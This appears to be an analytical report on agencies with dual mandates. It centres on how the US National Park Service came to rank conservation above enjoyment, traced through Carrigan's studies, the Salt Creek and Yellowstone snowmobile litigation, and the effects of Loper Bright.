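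### Comparing agencies with one purpose and with several

Case studies of troubled agencies can't show whether agencies with combined mandates generally perform worse. In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), public policy professor Christopher Carrigan compares a broad set of US federal agencies and finds that those balancing more programs perform worse. He traces most of the difficulty to programs that require an agency to support and restrain the same people. Employees of such agencies are generally less sure how their work connects to the agency's goals and priorities, which helps explain why the agencies are less likely to meet those goals.

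In Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, the worker knows exactly which task pays, whereas Carrigan's employees are unsure what their agency expects of them. An agency with confused employees may do both jobs badly without putting either first, so a low performance score alone isn't a sign of drift.

Legislatures also don't assign mandates at random. They may give several purposes to one agency because the problem is complicated, or because lawmakers disagreed and left the agency to sort it out. Such an agency would probably struggle under any design. Poor performance can also change the mandate, if Congress responds to a failure by adding or removing duties. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences between agencies, but no one has randomly assigned different mandates to similar agencies. Carrigan's result makes it reasonable to expect trouble from a combined mandate, but a drafter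 can't use it to estimate how much better a particular agency would do with only one purpose.

Carrigan himself doesn't conclude that governments should split agencies with two purposes. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2017) challenges the view that competing missions explain the failures behind the US housing and financial crisis, the Gulf oil spill (where the agency regulating offshore drilling also had other duties) and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Part of the trouble with that view is that it starts from disasters. A study of quiet years would also find plenty of regulators with two purposes because, as Biber points out, almost every federal agency has more than one goal.

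### The case for keeping both purposes in one agency

The usual argument for a combined mandate is that the two jobs require the same knowledge, or that someone has to coordinate them. In a park, for example, whoever chooses a road's route has to know about the meadow beside it. Biber thinks it would be "just plain silly" to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same piece of land. Each would have to check its plans with the others, and if Congress created another body to settle their disputes, that body would face the original conflict again.

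*Clarity or collaboration* (Carrigan, 2017) presents a formal model of the tradeoff in giving one agency several roles. The agency suffers because its staff don't know which goal has priority, but it can still do better than two agencies if the tasks that serve those goals need coordination. Carrigan finds that coordination becomes more important when the ambiguity does more damage, so the agencies that look most in need of a split may also be the ones that would lose most from it.

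Suppose Congress splits the invented agency in two and fixes the staff at 8 for promotion and 92 for restraint, but the new bodies coordinate poorly, which makes everyone's work somewhat less valuable. If people notice a fifth of the avoided harm, the split is still an improvement unless it wastes more than about 23 percent of the total benefit. If they notice only a twentieth, the split can waste up to about 56 percent and still be an improvement. These figures overstate the case for separation because they assume that Congress knows the right staffing. If Congress itself notices only a twentieth of the avoided harm, it may well give the restraint body three of the 100 employees.

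Ranking an agency's purposes can also cause problems, because the agency may neglect those ranked lower. Lee (2019), a law professor, examines the idea that each agency should have a core mission. Congress can give the agency's other tasks to someone else, or the agency itself can put one mission first. Lee argues that the second option encourages the agency to pay selective attention to its work. Carrigan likewise warns that an agency told to favor some of its goals may neglect the rest. If a ranking favors restraint strongly enough to overcome its low visibility, the agency could therefore neglect promotion, which matters if the legislature wanted both.

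## Ranking the purposes in the parks: Congress, policy and the courts

Conservation now ranks above enjoyment in the national parks, although Congress has never rewritten the 1916 sentence to rank them. The ranking took shape over about thirty years, through two laws, a few court decisions and the Park Service's policy manual. The plainest version is in the manual, which is also the easiest of these to change.

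### What Congress added in 1970 and 1978

For years the National Park Service protected its recreation areas less strictly than its older parks. In the General Authorities Act of 1970, quoted in *Chapter 1* of the Service's current manual, Congress declared that all these places, "though distinct in character", formed one national park system. The Act didn't rank conservation and enjoyment, but it weakened the case for running a recreation area by looser standards than Yellowstone. In *Bicycle Trails Council v. Babbitt* (1996), a federal appeals court held that Congress had required the Service to end this difference in protection.

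The next law followed a dispute over timber companies logging land beside Redwood National Park in California. The damage threatened the park, and the Service had failed to deal with it. The Sierra Club sued, and in 1974 and 1975 a federal court ruled that the government had broken the law. Lockhart (2000) explains in *New Nonimpairment Policy Projected for the National Park System* that these decisions set enforceable limits on what the Service could allow through inaction as well as action. Lockhart, a law professor, favored strict protection and wrote a brief for a parks advocacy group. Until the Redwood rulings, the Service had mostly decided for itself what the 1916 Act required.

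Congress enlarged the park in 1978 and used the same bill to add two sentences about the whole system. They require the "promotion and regulation" of the parks to be consistent with the 1916 purpose. They also forbid the Service to manage parks "in derogation of" (in ways that diminish) "the values and purposes" for which Congress established them, except where Congress has "directly and specifically" provided otherwise. Kent's original bill had contained a similar ban.

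This wording alone isn't quite a ranking, because a park's purposes include enjoyment, and closing a popular road could arguably derogate from that purpose. The Senate committee's report on the bill is much firmer. It describes the Secretary's duty to carry out the 1916 mandate as "absolute" and not open to compromise, and it rules out any decision that would compromise a park's natural resources without specific authority from Congress. But a committee report isn't law, and even an absolute duty to leave parks "unimpaired" depends on what that word means. The Service treats "derogation" and "impairment" as two names for one standard, so on its reading the 1978 law reinforced the 1916 Act without changing it.

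Lockhart found that Congress had expected judges to use the amendment to settle disputes over harm from neighboring land. Judges rarely did so over the next twenty years. Under the Service's 1988 manual, superintendents had to treat a possible impairment like a known one until they had resolved the doubt, but they decided for themselves what counted as impairment. Some concluded that they could impair a park's resources if visitors' needs required it.

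### A jeep track in a stream

Salt Creek runs through Canyonlands National Park in Utah and supports the park's largest area of streamside habitat apart from the Colorado and Green rivers. A rough jeep track follows the creek to Angel Arch, a well-known rock formation. In places the track runs along the stream bed, and there is no practical way to reroute it. Some vehicles broke down or got stuck, and a few leaked engine or transmission fluid into the water.

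The dispute over this track lasted ten years. Kimball (2005), the judge who decided it, recounts how it began in *Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance v. National Park Service*. Visits to Canyonlands quadrupled between 1984 and 1992. In December 1993 the Service proposed to close the last ten miles to Angel Arch, above a campsite called Peekaboo. The final plan, in January 1995, closed only half a mile and kept the rest open to twelve vehicles a day, ten private and two on commercial tours.

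According to Lockhart, the superintendent had meanwhile heard from several influential congressmen, including James Hansen of Utah, who chaired the House parks subcommittee and sent a "particularly caustic" demand for an explanation. The superintendent was also trying to win support for enlarging the park. Lockhart thinks this must have affected the decision, but the superintendent did not cite it as a reason, saying instead that permits would reduce the damage enough.

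The Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance, an environmental group, sued in June 1995. The Service replied that the law required it to balance conservation against enjoyment, and that it had struck a reasonable balance. It also argued that a ban on any impairment would close most of the backcountry to people on foot, because hikers' boots break the living crust that covers some of the park's desert soils. Anyone drafting a strict rule has to answer this practical objection.

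In 1998 the district court ruled that Congress did not allow the Service to permit activities that "permanently impair unique park resources", and it banned vehicles above Peekaboo. It upheld driving along other stream beds in the park, where it found no permanent harm to anything unique, because Congress had not specified how to weigh protection against enjoyment there. By Lockhart's count, this was only the third decision to enforce the ban on impairment directly, after the two Redwood rulings. He welcomed it but objected that nothing in the Act limits the ban to unique resources or permanent damage.

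Groups of four-wheel-drive enthusiasts appealed, though the Service did not. The Service then told the appeals court that it had reconsidered what the Organic Act meant. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Utah and nearby states, reversed the ruling in August 2000. It used the test from *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, under which a judge first asked whether Congress had settled the precise question. If the statute was ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency in charge of it.

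The Tenth Circuit held that the lower court had asked a question that "predetermines the answer". Nobody had shown that permits for twelve vehicles a day would cause permanent impairment, and the Service had found in 1995 that any harm would be minor and temporary. The Act does not define impairment or explain how to weigh its severity and duration against public use. The judges agreed that the Act places an "overarching concern" on preservation, but they read it as letting the Service balance that concern against enjoyment, as long as the parks remained unimpaired. Under this reading, significant, permanent impairment would break the law, and lesser harm might also do so.

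They gave no weight to the Service's new reading, because it existed only in a legal brief and a draft manual. But if the Service formally adopted its policy before the case came back to trial, the lower court would have to consider how far to defer to it.

### The Service writes the rule

A month later, on September 15, 2000, the Service adopted the part of its manual that interprets the Organic Act. The complete manual followed in 2001. Under the manual, when conserving a park's resources conflicts with providing for their enjoyment, conservation is to be "predominant".

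Under the current edition, managers may not allow impairment, meaning roughly harm to the integrity of a park's resources or values, unless a law or the proclamation that created the park provides for it. Even where there is no risk of impairment, they must avoid or minimize harm as far as practicable, though they may accept some harm when a park's purposes require it. The Service also defines enjoyment to include that of people who appreciate a park from afar, so someone who never visits Salt Creek can still benefit from its protection.

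The Service exaggerates when it adds that courts have "consistently" interpreted the Act this way. The Tenth Circuit had just approved balancing, and in 1999 a federal court in California, reviewing a road project in Yosemite, had held that the Act did not require any particular decision to favor one value over the other.

The Service also had better evidence by then. The 1998 court order had kept vehicles off the upper track for the first long period since the park opened, so scientists could compare stretches of the creek. In the Service's 2002 assessment, "at risk" meant a stretch worked as a stream should but was vulnerable to damage.

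| Stretch of Salt Creek | Vehicles | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Still open | Yes | At risk, not improving |
| Closed by the court order | None since 1998 | At risk, improving |
| Above the Angel Arch turnoff | None for 25 years | Functioning properly |

The four-wheel-drive groups pointed out that the creek had improved since the 1950s, while people were driving in it. The Service credited most of that improvement to the end of livestock grazing in the mid-1970s. Nobody had assigned vehicles to stretches of the creek at random, so other differences between the stretches may have played a part. But one illegal trip of only four vehicle passes visibly set back the recovery above Peekaboo. The Service concluded that traffic kept the creek from recovering, and that a regularly recurring flood could then do major damage.

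These findings bear on the problem of invisible harm that Biber and others describe. The Service had run Canyonlands for more than thirty years without a good measure of the jeeps' effects, because it had no comparable period without jeeps on the upper track. It got such a period only because a judge stopped the traffic, in a ruling that a higher court later overturned.

The Service closed the ten miles to motor vehicles by a formal rule in June 2004. More than nine in ten commenters supported closure, both on the assessment and on the proposed rule. The four-wheel-drive groups challenged the rule, arguing that Congress had ordered a balance and that the Service therefore had no power to put conservation first.

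Kimball rejected the challenge in 2005. He gave the manual *Chevron* deference because he found that it had gone through almost as much public comment as a regulation and that the Service had made it binding on its staff. He then had to decide only whether the ranking was a reasonable reading of the Act, and he thought the text, the Senate report on the 1978 amendment and most earlier decisions supported it. He also cited Lane's 1918 letter about keeping the parks "absolutely unimpaired", but the letter is weak support for closing a road to motor vehicles because Lane also used it to admit cars to every park.

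The groups had a better historical argument about Canyonlands itself. In 1963 a Senate committee had expected the area's existing jeep tracks to become access roads for the new park. Kimball replied that this expectation did not forbid the Service to close a track, and neither did the park's statute. He also accepted the Service's reasons for changing its position, including the new measurements and its managers' confusion about what the Act allowed.

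The Service thus kept the track open in 1995 and closed it in 2004 under the same statute. Kimball held that the Service was permitted to rank conservation first, but not that Congress had required it to. The Tenth Circuit had pointed out that an agency may change its reading of ambiguous words and still receive deference, so a later administration could have sought deference for a less protective rule.

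### The attempt to soften it

By the time Kimball ruled, Interior Department officials were already trying to revise the Service's manual. Paul Hoffman, a political appointee who helped oversee the Service, heavily rewrote it in 2005. He had earlier led the chamber of commerce in Cody, Wyoming, near Yellowstone, and he told reporters that the 2001 edition was "anti-enjoyment". Public anger led Service officials to dismiss his draft as little more than devil's advocacy, according to *TWS, Others Blast Proposed Revisions to Management Policies* (2006) in the National Parks Traveler, a news site that plainly sided with the critics.

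A milder draft followed, and the Wilderness Society, a conservation group, responded with 34 pages of objections. It complained that the drafters had replaced the word "preserve" throughout, and that the new text would let some uses begin before the Service had judged their effects. It also objected to counting effects on visitors' enjoyment, as well as on resources, when judging impairment. That objection was weaker, since the 2001 edition already counted lost opportunities for enjoyment as part of impairment. Senior Service officials defended the revision by saying that managers needed more flexibility, because no one can run Yellowstone like Independence Hall. The *Traveler* agreed that parks differ but thought the existing manual already allowed for that.

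The critics largely won. On the day in June 2006 when the Service was due to release a new version, the National Parks Traveler's *The Latest On Revising the MPs* (2006) reported a rumor that "logic and common sense" were prevailing. The final text, the National Park Service's *Management Policies 2006* (2006), keeps conservation "predominant" when the parks' purposes conflict, and directs that future revisions should do the same. That instruction may discourage a later director from changing the rule, but it can't prevent the change, because the director could delete the instruction too.

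The 2006 text still appears to be in force in late 2026. The National Park Service's *What's New in Policy?*, updated in April 2026, lists no replacement and no draft open for comment.

### How far the ranking reaches

The manual binds the Service's employees, but the National Park Service's *Introduction* to the current edition allows the Secretary, an assistant secretary or the director to waive or modify any policy in writing, case by case. It also states that the policies are intended only to improve internal management and give nobody a right to enforce them in court. A hiking group that thinks a superintendent has put enjoyment first therefore can't sue just because the manual ranks conservation higher. It has to show that the decision broke a statute or that the Service acted arbitrarily, and the statute is much less clear than the manual about which purpose comes first.

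Senior officials can also change how managers weigh the purposes without changing the rule. In an April 2026 memo on hunting and trapping, for example, they told parks to limit closures that no law requires to "the minimum necessary", according to the National Parks Conservation Association (2026).

Apart from the long fight over snowmobiles in Yellowstone, courts have rarely corrected the balance the Service struck. Lockhart traces this deference to the early cases. In most of them the Service had restricted some use of a park, and judges upheld the restriction by stressing how much discretion the agency had. A few judges later relied on the same language to uphold decisions that allowed harm, with little analysis of whether the Act treats restricting use and allowing harm alike. The Yosemite court, for example, thought the Act would justify intervention only if the Service allowed a use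 that was clearly against the interests of future generations.

The record therefore doesn't fully support either side of the argument over dual mandates. The courts let the Service rank conservation first, which supports the view that an agency can overcome a vague mandate. But their deference would also have protected many decisions that put visitors first, so the ranking held at Salt Creek mainly because the Service's leaders wanted it to.

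Congress can also make exceptions for particular parks, and a park's own statute prevails over the manual where it gives explicit guidance. Managers must allow any use the law requires and can only try to limit the damage. They may allow a use the law merely authorizes, as long as it causes neither impairment nor what the Service considers unacceptable harm. Parks in Alaska are also subject to a separate statute.

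The Service reads these exceptions narrowly. The law has to provide for the activity explicitly, in terms that leave managers no way to avoid impairing the park. But the manual is looser than the 1978 law about who can make an exception. Congress reserved that power for itself, while the manual also accepts an exception in the presidential proclamation that created a park.

### After Loper Bright

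In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that judges must now exercise independent judgment about what a statute means. They no longer have to accept an agency's reading just because it is reasonable.

The Supreme Court's rejection of *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright* removes the main ground of the 2005 Salt Creek decision. The closure itself is probably safe, because the Court said it was not calling earlier *Chevron* decisions into question. Kimball also found the manual's reasoning thorough and persuasive enough to deserve controlling weight even without *Chevron*. This kind of respect is called *Skidmore* deference, after a 1944 case, and its future is uncertain. SCOTUSblog notes that the justices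 cited *Skidmore* with approval nine times in *Loper Bright* but did not mention it in the following year.

The Tenth Circuit's opinion of 2000 may now matter more than Kimball's. That court had no formal agency policy to consider, so it read the Organic Act without deference, as *Loper Bright* now requires. It concluded that the Service may balance the two purposes as long as it leaves the parks unimpaired. A judge who followed that opinion would limit how much harm the Service may allow, but would not impose a general duty to put conservation first within that limit. The Organic Act's age would probably not entitle the Service's own reading to deference. According to *Siren Retail Corporation* (2026), an article from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that supports the end of deference, the Tenth Circuit is among several appeals courts that now insist on independent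 judgment, even for founding statutes that predate modern administrative law.

The Service will still have room to decide particular cases. CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a guide for lawyers who defend agencies, distinguishes deference to an agency's reading of a law from discretion that the law gives the agency. The Organic Act lets the Secretary make the rules he "deems necessary or proper" for using and managing the parks. A court could therefore decide for itself what "unimpaired" means and still leave the Service to judge whether twelve jeeps a day would impair a creek.

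This would strengthen the ranking if judges find that the best reading of the Act puts conservation first, because a director could not then weaken that priority by revising a manual. If they find instead that the Act only permits balancing, the Service could probably still choose to favor conservation, but it could not claim that Congress required it to.

Agencies have already used *Loper Bright* to withdraw protections. The Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service proposed to narrow what counts as "harm" to wildlife under the Endangered Species Act, and E&E News' *Chevron's demise could snarl Trump environmental agenda* reported that the ruling was their only argument. The government announced the final change in July 2026, and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026) applauded it. A future Park Service could likewise argue that making conservation "predominant"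 is not the best reading of a sentence that also requires enjoyment.

No court seems to have decided that question since 2024. The most prominent park case so far concerns history exhibits. *Judge blocks Trump national park history purge* (Richards, 2026) reports that in June a federal judge in Massachusetts, Angel Kelley, ordered parks to restore material on subjects such as slavery and climate change that they had removed on the administration's instructions. Kelley wrote that the government's stewardship of the sites carries a responsibility "to present history in full". An appeals court then ruled that the Service need not restore the exhibits immediately (Richards, 2026, *Court hands Trump temporary win in fight over NPS history exhibits*). Law360's *Trump Admin Appeals Block Of DC Golf Course Work* reports that the administration is also appealing an order that stopped tree removals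 at the East Potomac Golf Course in Washington.

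## Writing a test that decides conflicts: impairment and Yellowstone's snowmobiles

The Park Service's manual ranks conservation above enjoyment, but the ranking applies only when a superintendent finds that the two conflict. The Service therefore needs a test for when a use does too much harm. Congress did not supply one in 1916, so the Service eventually wrote its own and applied it for years to snowmobiles in Yellowstone National Park. Between 2000 and 2013, it gave six different answers to how many snowmobiles the park could take, although the Organic Act did not change.

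### The test as a procedure

Before approving anything that could impair a park, a manager has to work through four steps, which the National Park Service sets out in its manual:

1. Identify the resources and values that the action would affect. These include scenery, wildlife, air, soils and historic buildings, but also dark night skies and the natural soundscape, meaning the sounds a place has without human noise. Opportunities to enjoy these things count too, as long as the enjoyment doesn't impair them.
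2. Judge whether the action would harm the integrity of any of them, which is what impairment means. The manager weighs how severe the effect is, when it happens, how long it lasts, and what it adds to harm from other sources. Impairment is more likely if the resource is necessary to the purposes in the park's founding law, key to the park's integrity, or significant in the park's own plans. It is less likely if the harm is an unavoidable result of work to preserve or restore the park.
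3. Apply a lower bar, because the point at which impairment begins "is not always readily apparent". Managers must also refuse uses with "unacceptable impacts". An impact is unacceptable if, for example, it makes the park unhealthy for visitors or employees, holds back the conditions the park is trying to reach, or unreasonably interferes with the natural soundscape.
4. Record a written determination that the action will not cause impairment. A manager who can't make that determination may not approve the action. If an existing activity turns out to be impairing the park, the manager must end the impairment as soon as reasonably possible.

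The steps are clear, but words such as "integrity" and "unreasonably" leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies them, normally the park's superintendent, subject to the regional director's approval. The superintendent has to consider environmental studies, expert advice and public comments. In answers to staff questions in 2002, however, the National Park Service said its scientists can only recommend a finding of impairment. The superintendent may decide against them, but must keep their views on file, where a court can read them.

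The 2002 answers relaxed the 1988 rule on possible impairments. Managers may admit that they don't know what an action will do and still approve it, if they record a reasonable explanation. They must first obtain any missing information that is essential to the choice, unless the cost would be exorbitant. In a case about Glacier Bay in Alaska, a court refused to let the Service act before it knew the effects and then monitor them afterwards.

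The National Park Service's *Interim Technical Guidance on Assessing Impacts and Impairment to Natural Resources* (2003) suggests that a manager who lacks information should consider the worst case. A finding of no impairment is easy to justify if the worst case would be acceptable; otherwise, the manager needs more data or a much better argument.

The guidance draws no "bright line" between an impact and an impairment. Environmental studies grade effects as negligible, minor, moderate or major. Under the guidance, every impairment is a major effect, but some major effects are not impairments. Since major is the highest grade, the scale can rule out impairment but can't show that it has occurred.

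Managers also have reasons to avoid the word "impairment." A finding of it obliges the Service to stop the activity, however popular. The 2002 answers told staff not even to imply impairment in a funding request unless an approved study had documented it. But a lenient finding can also cause trouble later. The 2003 guidance points out that companies upwind or upstream of a park may want the Service to judge their pollution as gently as it judges its own activities.

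### From a bison lawsuit to a ban

Snowmobiles first entered Yellowstone in 1963. The Service adopted a policy encouraging them in 1968 and began grooming the snow-covered roads in 1971. Before the Service set daily limits, an average of 795 snowmobiles entered on a winter day and about 1,400 on peak days. Cars outnumbered snowmobiles by 16 to 1, yet the snowmobiles' two-stroke engines produced 68 percent of the park's carbon monoxide over the year.

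The lawsuits began over bison. In the winter of 1996–97 many left the park, some along the groomed roads, and officials killed more than 1,000 to protect cattle from the disease brucellosis. The Fund for Animals, an advocacy group, sued in 1997, and the Service settled by promising a full study of winter use.

The Service's 1999 draft favored keeping snowmobiles, with limits on their noise and emissions. By October 2000 the Service had switched to phasing them out and carrying visitors in snowcoaches, which are vans or buses fitted to run on snow. It based its decision that November on a finding of impairment, concluding that the existing level of snowmobile use was harming the integrity of the park's air, wildlife and natural soundscape. An Interior official signed the rule on January 18, 2001, in the last days of the Clinton administration.

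The Bush administration put the rule on hold, settled a lawsuit by snowmobile manufacturers and ordered another study. The table gives the daily limits for Yellowstone alone.

| Decision | Snowmobiles a day | The Service's reason | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–01 | None, after a phase-out | Existing use impaired the park | First stage in force for eight weeks; struck down in 2004 |
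| 2003 | 950 | New engines were cleaner and quieter | Struck down within a week |
| 2004 | 720 | A stopgap, with guides and cleaner machines | Covered five winters instead of three |
| 2007 | 540 | Effects would be acceptable | Struck down in 2008 |
| 2009 | 318 | Close to recent use, pending a long-term plan | Extended through the winter of 2013–14 |
| 2013 | 50 groups, averaging seven machines | A guided group and a snowcoach should have comparable effects | Became the long-term rule |

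The case for allowing 950 snowmobiles a day was that the facts had changed, because new four-stroke engines emitted over 90 percent less hydrocarbon and over 70 percent less carbon monoxide than the old engines and made about half as much noise. Judge Emmet Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia still struck down the plan in *Fund for Animals v. Norton* (2003), holding that an agency owes a fuller explanation when it reverses itself than when it decides for the first time.

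His ruling, issued the night before the season opened, revived the phase-out, whose first stage allowed 493 snowmobiles a day. Wyoming said local outfitters had spent $1.2 million on cleaner machines, relying on the 2003 rule. The state turned to the federal court in Wyoming, where Judge Clarence Brimmer blocked the phase-out in February 2004 and struck it down that October.

Brimmer concluded that officials had chosen a ban for political reasons and then consulted people only as a formality. Because of a publishing error, the official notice of the final study appeared on the day that comments were due. He also criticized the Service for not studying what a much larger fleet of snowcoaches would do to the park. Although he thought the ban was a bad decision, he rejected the manufacturers' claim that it violated the Organic Act.

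### What the monitors recorded

The temporary plan of November 2004 allowed 720 snowmobiles a day. Each had to travel with a commercial guide and meet "best available technology" standards, limits on noise and emissions that the new four-stroke machines could satisfy. Actual use was far below the limit, partly because many people were unsure whether the park was open to snowmobiles. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that later joined a suit against the Service, put the average at 263 a day over the five winters before the 2008 ruling, in *Federal Court Rules Clean Air, Wildlife, Quiet Must Come First*.

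The Service thus had several winters of data on light, guided use. Sullivan set out the results in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Greater Yellowstone Coalition v. Kempthorne* (2008). For noise, the Service measured how much of the day, from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m., people could hear snowmobiles or snowcoaches, and it had set a level for each kind of place above which the effect counted as major. In the winter of 2005–06, an average of 256 snowmobiles and 32 snowcoaches a day produced these readings:

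| Place | Major effect if audible for more than | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Road from West Yellowstone to Madison | 50% of the day | 59% |
| Old Faithful | 75% of the day | About 67%, but above 75% around a quarter of the time |
| Backcountry | 20% of the day | 26% |

Air quality was good by national standards, but staff at the West Entrance breathed some benzene. At one kiosk it averaged 0.0035 parts per million in a 2005 study and slightly less in 2006. The federal health agency for toxic substances considers 0.003 parts per million safe to breathe all year without appreciable risk of harm, though that level does not account for cancer. Two samples in 2006 also exceeded the agency's higher level for shorter exposure. All the readings were far below the legal workplace limit of 1 part per million, and the Service pointed out that nobody worked in the kiosk every day of the year.

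Biologists recorded thousands of encounters between animals and vehicles. Bison showed no visible response in 80 percent of their encounters and ran, walked away or charged in about 7 percent. One study concluded that recent restrictions had kept disturbance too low to measurably affect the animals' fitness. It recommended holding traffic at or below the level of the previous three winters, when 260 to 290 snowmobiles entered the park each day.

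In November 2007 the Service set the limit at 540 snowmobiles a day. It predicted a "major" adverse effect on how much of the day people would hear engines. Yet it found that none of the seven options it had studied, including one that allowed 1,025, would cause impairment or even unacceptable impacts.

The Service defended the plan by saying that the noise and air thresholds were early warnings and had never marked the point at which an effect became unacceptable. It also expected 540 snowmobiles only on the busiest days, so average use would stay about the same. Its most important argument for anyone drafting a mandate was that conservation ranks first only when a use has unacceptable impacts. Since the Service had judged these impacts acceptable, it saw no conflict for the ranking to decide. If a court accepted that argument, the official who applies the test could avoid the ranking by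 calling the harm acceptable.

### Two judges, one Act

Sullivan did not accept it, and held in September 2008, much as Winks had argued, that the word "unimpaired" limits enjoyment, not conservation. The Service can allow some harm, but under its own manual it must explain why the harm is "necessary and appropriate" to the park's purposes. Its lawyers had given the example of felling a tree to restore the view at a battlefield park. The conservation groups replied that the Service had never explained how snowmobiling similarly served Yellowstone's purposes.

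Sullivan's main objection was that he couldn't tell where the Service drew the line between acceptable and unacceptable harm. The Service denied that its monitoring thresholds marked that line, but it didn't identify anything else that did. A graphic in the manual places unacceptable impacts between acceptable ones and impairment, but it has no units. National air standards couldn't serve as the line either, because the old, unregulated traffic had never exceeded them and the Service still agreed that this traffic had impaired the park.

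He also found that some of the Service's measures hid the harm:

- The Service predicted that people would hear engines in 13.8 percent of the park under the new plan, down from 14.4 percent, and called this beneficial. The improvement was confined to places where engines were audible less than a tenth of the time. The area where people would hear them at least half the time tripled, from 0.6 to 1.8 percent of the park.
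- The Service relied on a computer model that had underestimated loudness at eight of twelve test sites and never overestimated it.
- It judged wildlife by whether populations declined, although a federal regulation bars snowmobiles that "disturb wildlife". It gave similar grades to an option with no snowmobiles and one with 1,025.

He thought it arbitrary to set a high limit of 540 and hope that, as predicted, few days would reach it.

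On the day Sullivan ruled, Brimmer was hearing a challenge to the same plan from Wyoming, one of its counties and snowmobile groups, who objected to the limit and to compulsory guides. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order Implementing Temporary Remedy and Granting Motion to Intervene* (2008), Brimmer wrote that he would have upheld the plan. He considered the Service's investigation thorough, found nothing arbitrary in the record, and would have given the Service wide discretion as the expert body. He also complained that a court 2,000 miles away had decided a matter on which many Wyoming livelihoods depended.

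He accepted that he couldn't overturn Sullivan's order. But the park needed a rule for the coming winter, so he revived the 2004 limit of 720 and removed its expiry date. So a judge who thought a limit of 540 lawful restored a higher one, just as the Service was proposing to replace the plan with a stricter one. When park officials announced that they would follow his ruling, the National Parks Traveler's *Dueling Judges Push Yellowstone National Park Snowmobile Limit Back to 720* (2008) suggested that they had been creative in choosing between the judges.

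The two judges disagreed more about how much the Service had to explain than about the Organic Act. Neither derived a number from the Act. Sullivan never held that it requires a ban, and Brimmer had held in 2004 that it permits one. Sullivan's opinion is more persuasive on the 540 plan because he tested the Service's conclusions against its own readings, while Brimmer only stated that the record was sound. Brimmer had less reason to go into detail, since his view could no longer save the plan. Still, in 2004 he had faulted the Service for adopting a ban without enough explanation, and he asked for much less explanation when it adopted a limit that allowed more snowmobiles.

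### Guides, engines and groups

The next limit was 318 snowmobiles a day. The National Park Service's *Special Regulations; Areas of the National Park System* (2009) explains that this allowed slightly more than recent average use while cutting off the peaks. The busiest day of the previous five winters had 557 snowmobiles, so entries had never reached a park-wide limit of 720, and a limit of 540 would have been only 17 below the record. Entries had exceeded 318 on 63 of the 252 days the park was open in the last three winters.

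This time the Service tried to explain why snowmobiles were necessary. It argued that they are a form of transport, like cars in summer, and that Yellowstone is too large for visitors to reach its sights in winter without a motor vehicle. That shows a need for vehicles but not for snowmobiles in particular, since snowcoaches could carry the same people. The Service answered that snowcoaches were no better for the park.

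Its monitoring gave this answer some support. On a typical day in the winter of 2008–09, there were 31 snowmobile groups and 29 snowcoaches, each carrying about nine people. Snowcoaches caused 94 percent of the loudest events. They also burned more fuel per passenger, and animals moved away from them slightly more often. In earlier monitoring, however, snowmobiles had accounted for most of the audible engine noise during the day, so the comparison depends partly on whether one measures loudness or duration. Still, Brimmer had been right in 2004 that the Service should study snowcoaches before relying on them.

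Wyoming asked Brimmer for 720 again, the National Parks Traveler reported, but the limit stayed at 318. The Service meant that limit to last two winters. The National Park Service's *Special Regulations; Areas of the National Park System, Yellowstone National Park* (2012) says that the Service received more than 59,000 public comments on a draft of the long-term plan, some of which raised reasonable questions about the plan's effects. It also says that the Service then decided to study the matter further and extended the limit.

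The long-term rule, the National Park Service's *Special Regulations; Areas of the National Park System; Yellowstone National Park* (2013), came in October of that year and counts "transportation events" instead of individual vehicles. One event is a snowcoach or a guided group of up to ten snowmobiles, with an average of seven over the season. The park allows 110 events a day, at most 50 of them snowmobile groups. Tour operators can swap their snowmobile groups for snowcoaches, and those who buy even cleaner machines may run slightly larger groups. Four of the 50 snowmobile groups are for people with a non-commercial guide, with no more than five machines each.

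The Service also lowered the noise and carbon monoxide limits for snowmobiles and set standards for every snowcoach. The 2007 plan would have set standards for every snowcoach by 2011, but Sullivan struck it down. Only about a quarter of the 78 commercial snowcoaches already met either standard.

Grouping snowmobiles reduces the share of the day with engine noise, the problem that had caused the Service the most trouble in court. Seven snowmobiles riding together are louder than one, but they leave longer quiet periods than seven riding separately. Supporters also expected grouping to keep the noise from spreading around the park's main loop road, according to the National Parks Traveler's *Yellowstone National Park's Final Winter-Use Rule Published In Federal Register*.

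Because the average of seven applies over a whole season, a single day can be much busier. If every operator sent out full groups on the same day, 480 snowmobiles could enter, not far below the 540 that Sullivan had rejected. Yet the National Parks Conservation Association, which had sued over the 540 plan, largely welcomed the new rule, probably because of the seasonal average and the cleaner engines. NPCA (2013) expected a cleaner and quieter park, though it still objected to keeping the east entrance open.

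Monitoring results have been mostly encouraging since guides and cleaner engines became compulsory. By 2013 the Service had seven years of data showing better air. In 2008–09 its benzene and formaldehyde readings stayed at or below levels that earlier readings had exceeded. Thirty-five years of animal counts showed no link between winter traffic and the numbers of elk or bison. The Service also credits guides with fewer accidents and less disturbance of wildlife. These are the Service's own findings, and they can't show which measure helped most, because guides, new engines and much lower traffic arrived at about the same time. Four-stroke engines emit more benzene than the old ones, so lower traffic may explain much of the drop in benzene.

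### What the test decided, and what it left open

Despite the finding of impairment in 2000, the Service allowed unlimited snowmobiles in the winter of 2002–03, but every later plan set a daily limit. Even in its 2007 decision, the Service acknowledged that it had no new evidence against the 2000 finding. The test also required the Service to write down its conclusions beside its data, so Sullivan could see that they didn't match.

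The test did not settle how to measure harm. The Service had to choose whether to average noise over two million acres or measure it along the roads, where most visitors are. It also had to choose whether to judge harm to wildlife by disturbed animals or by shrinking herds, and whether to compare a plan with recent winters or with the much worse 1990s. Each choice could change the result, and no rule fixed these choices in advance, so the Service could make them again with every plan.

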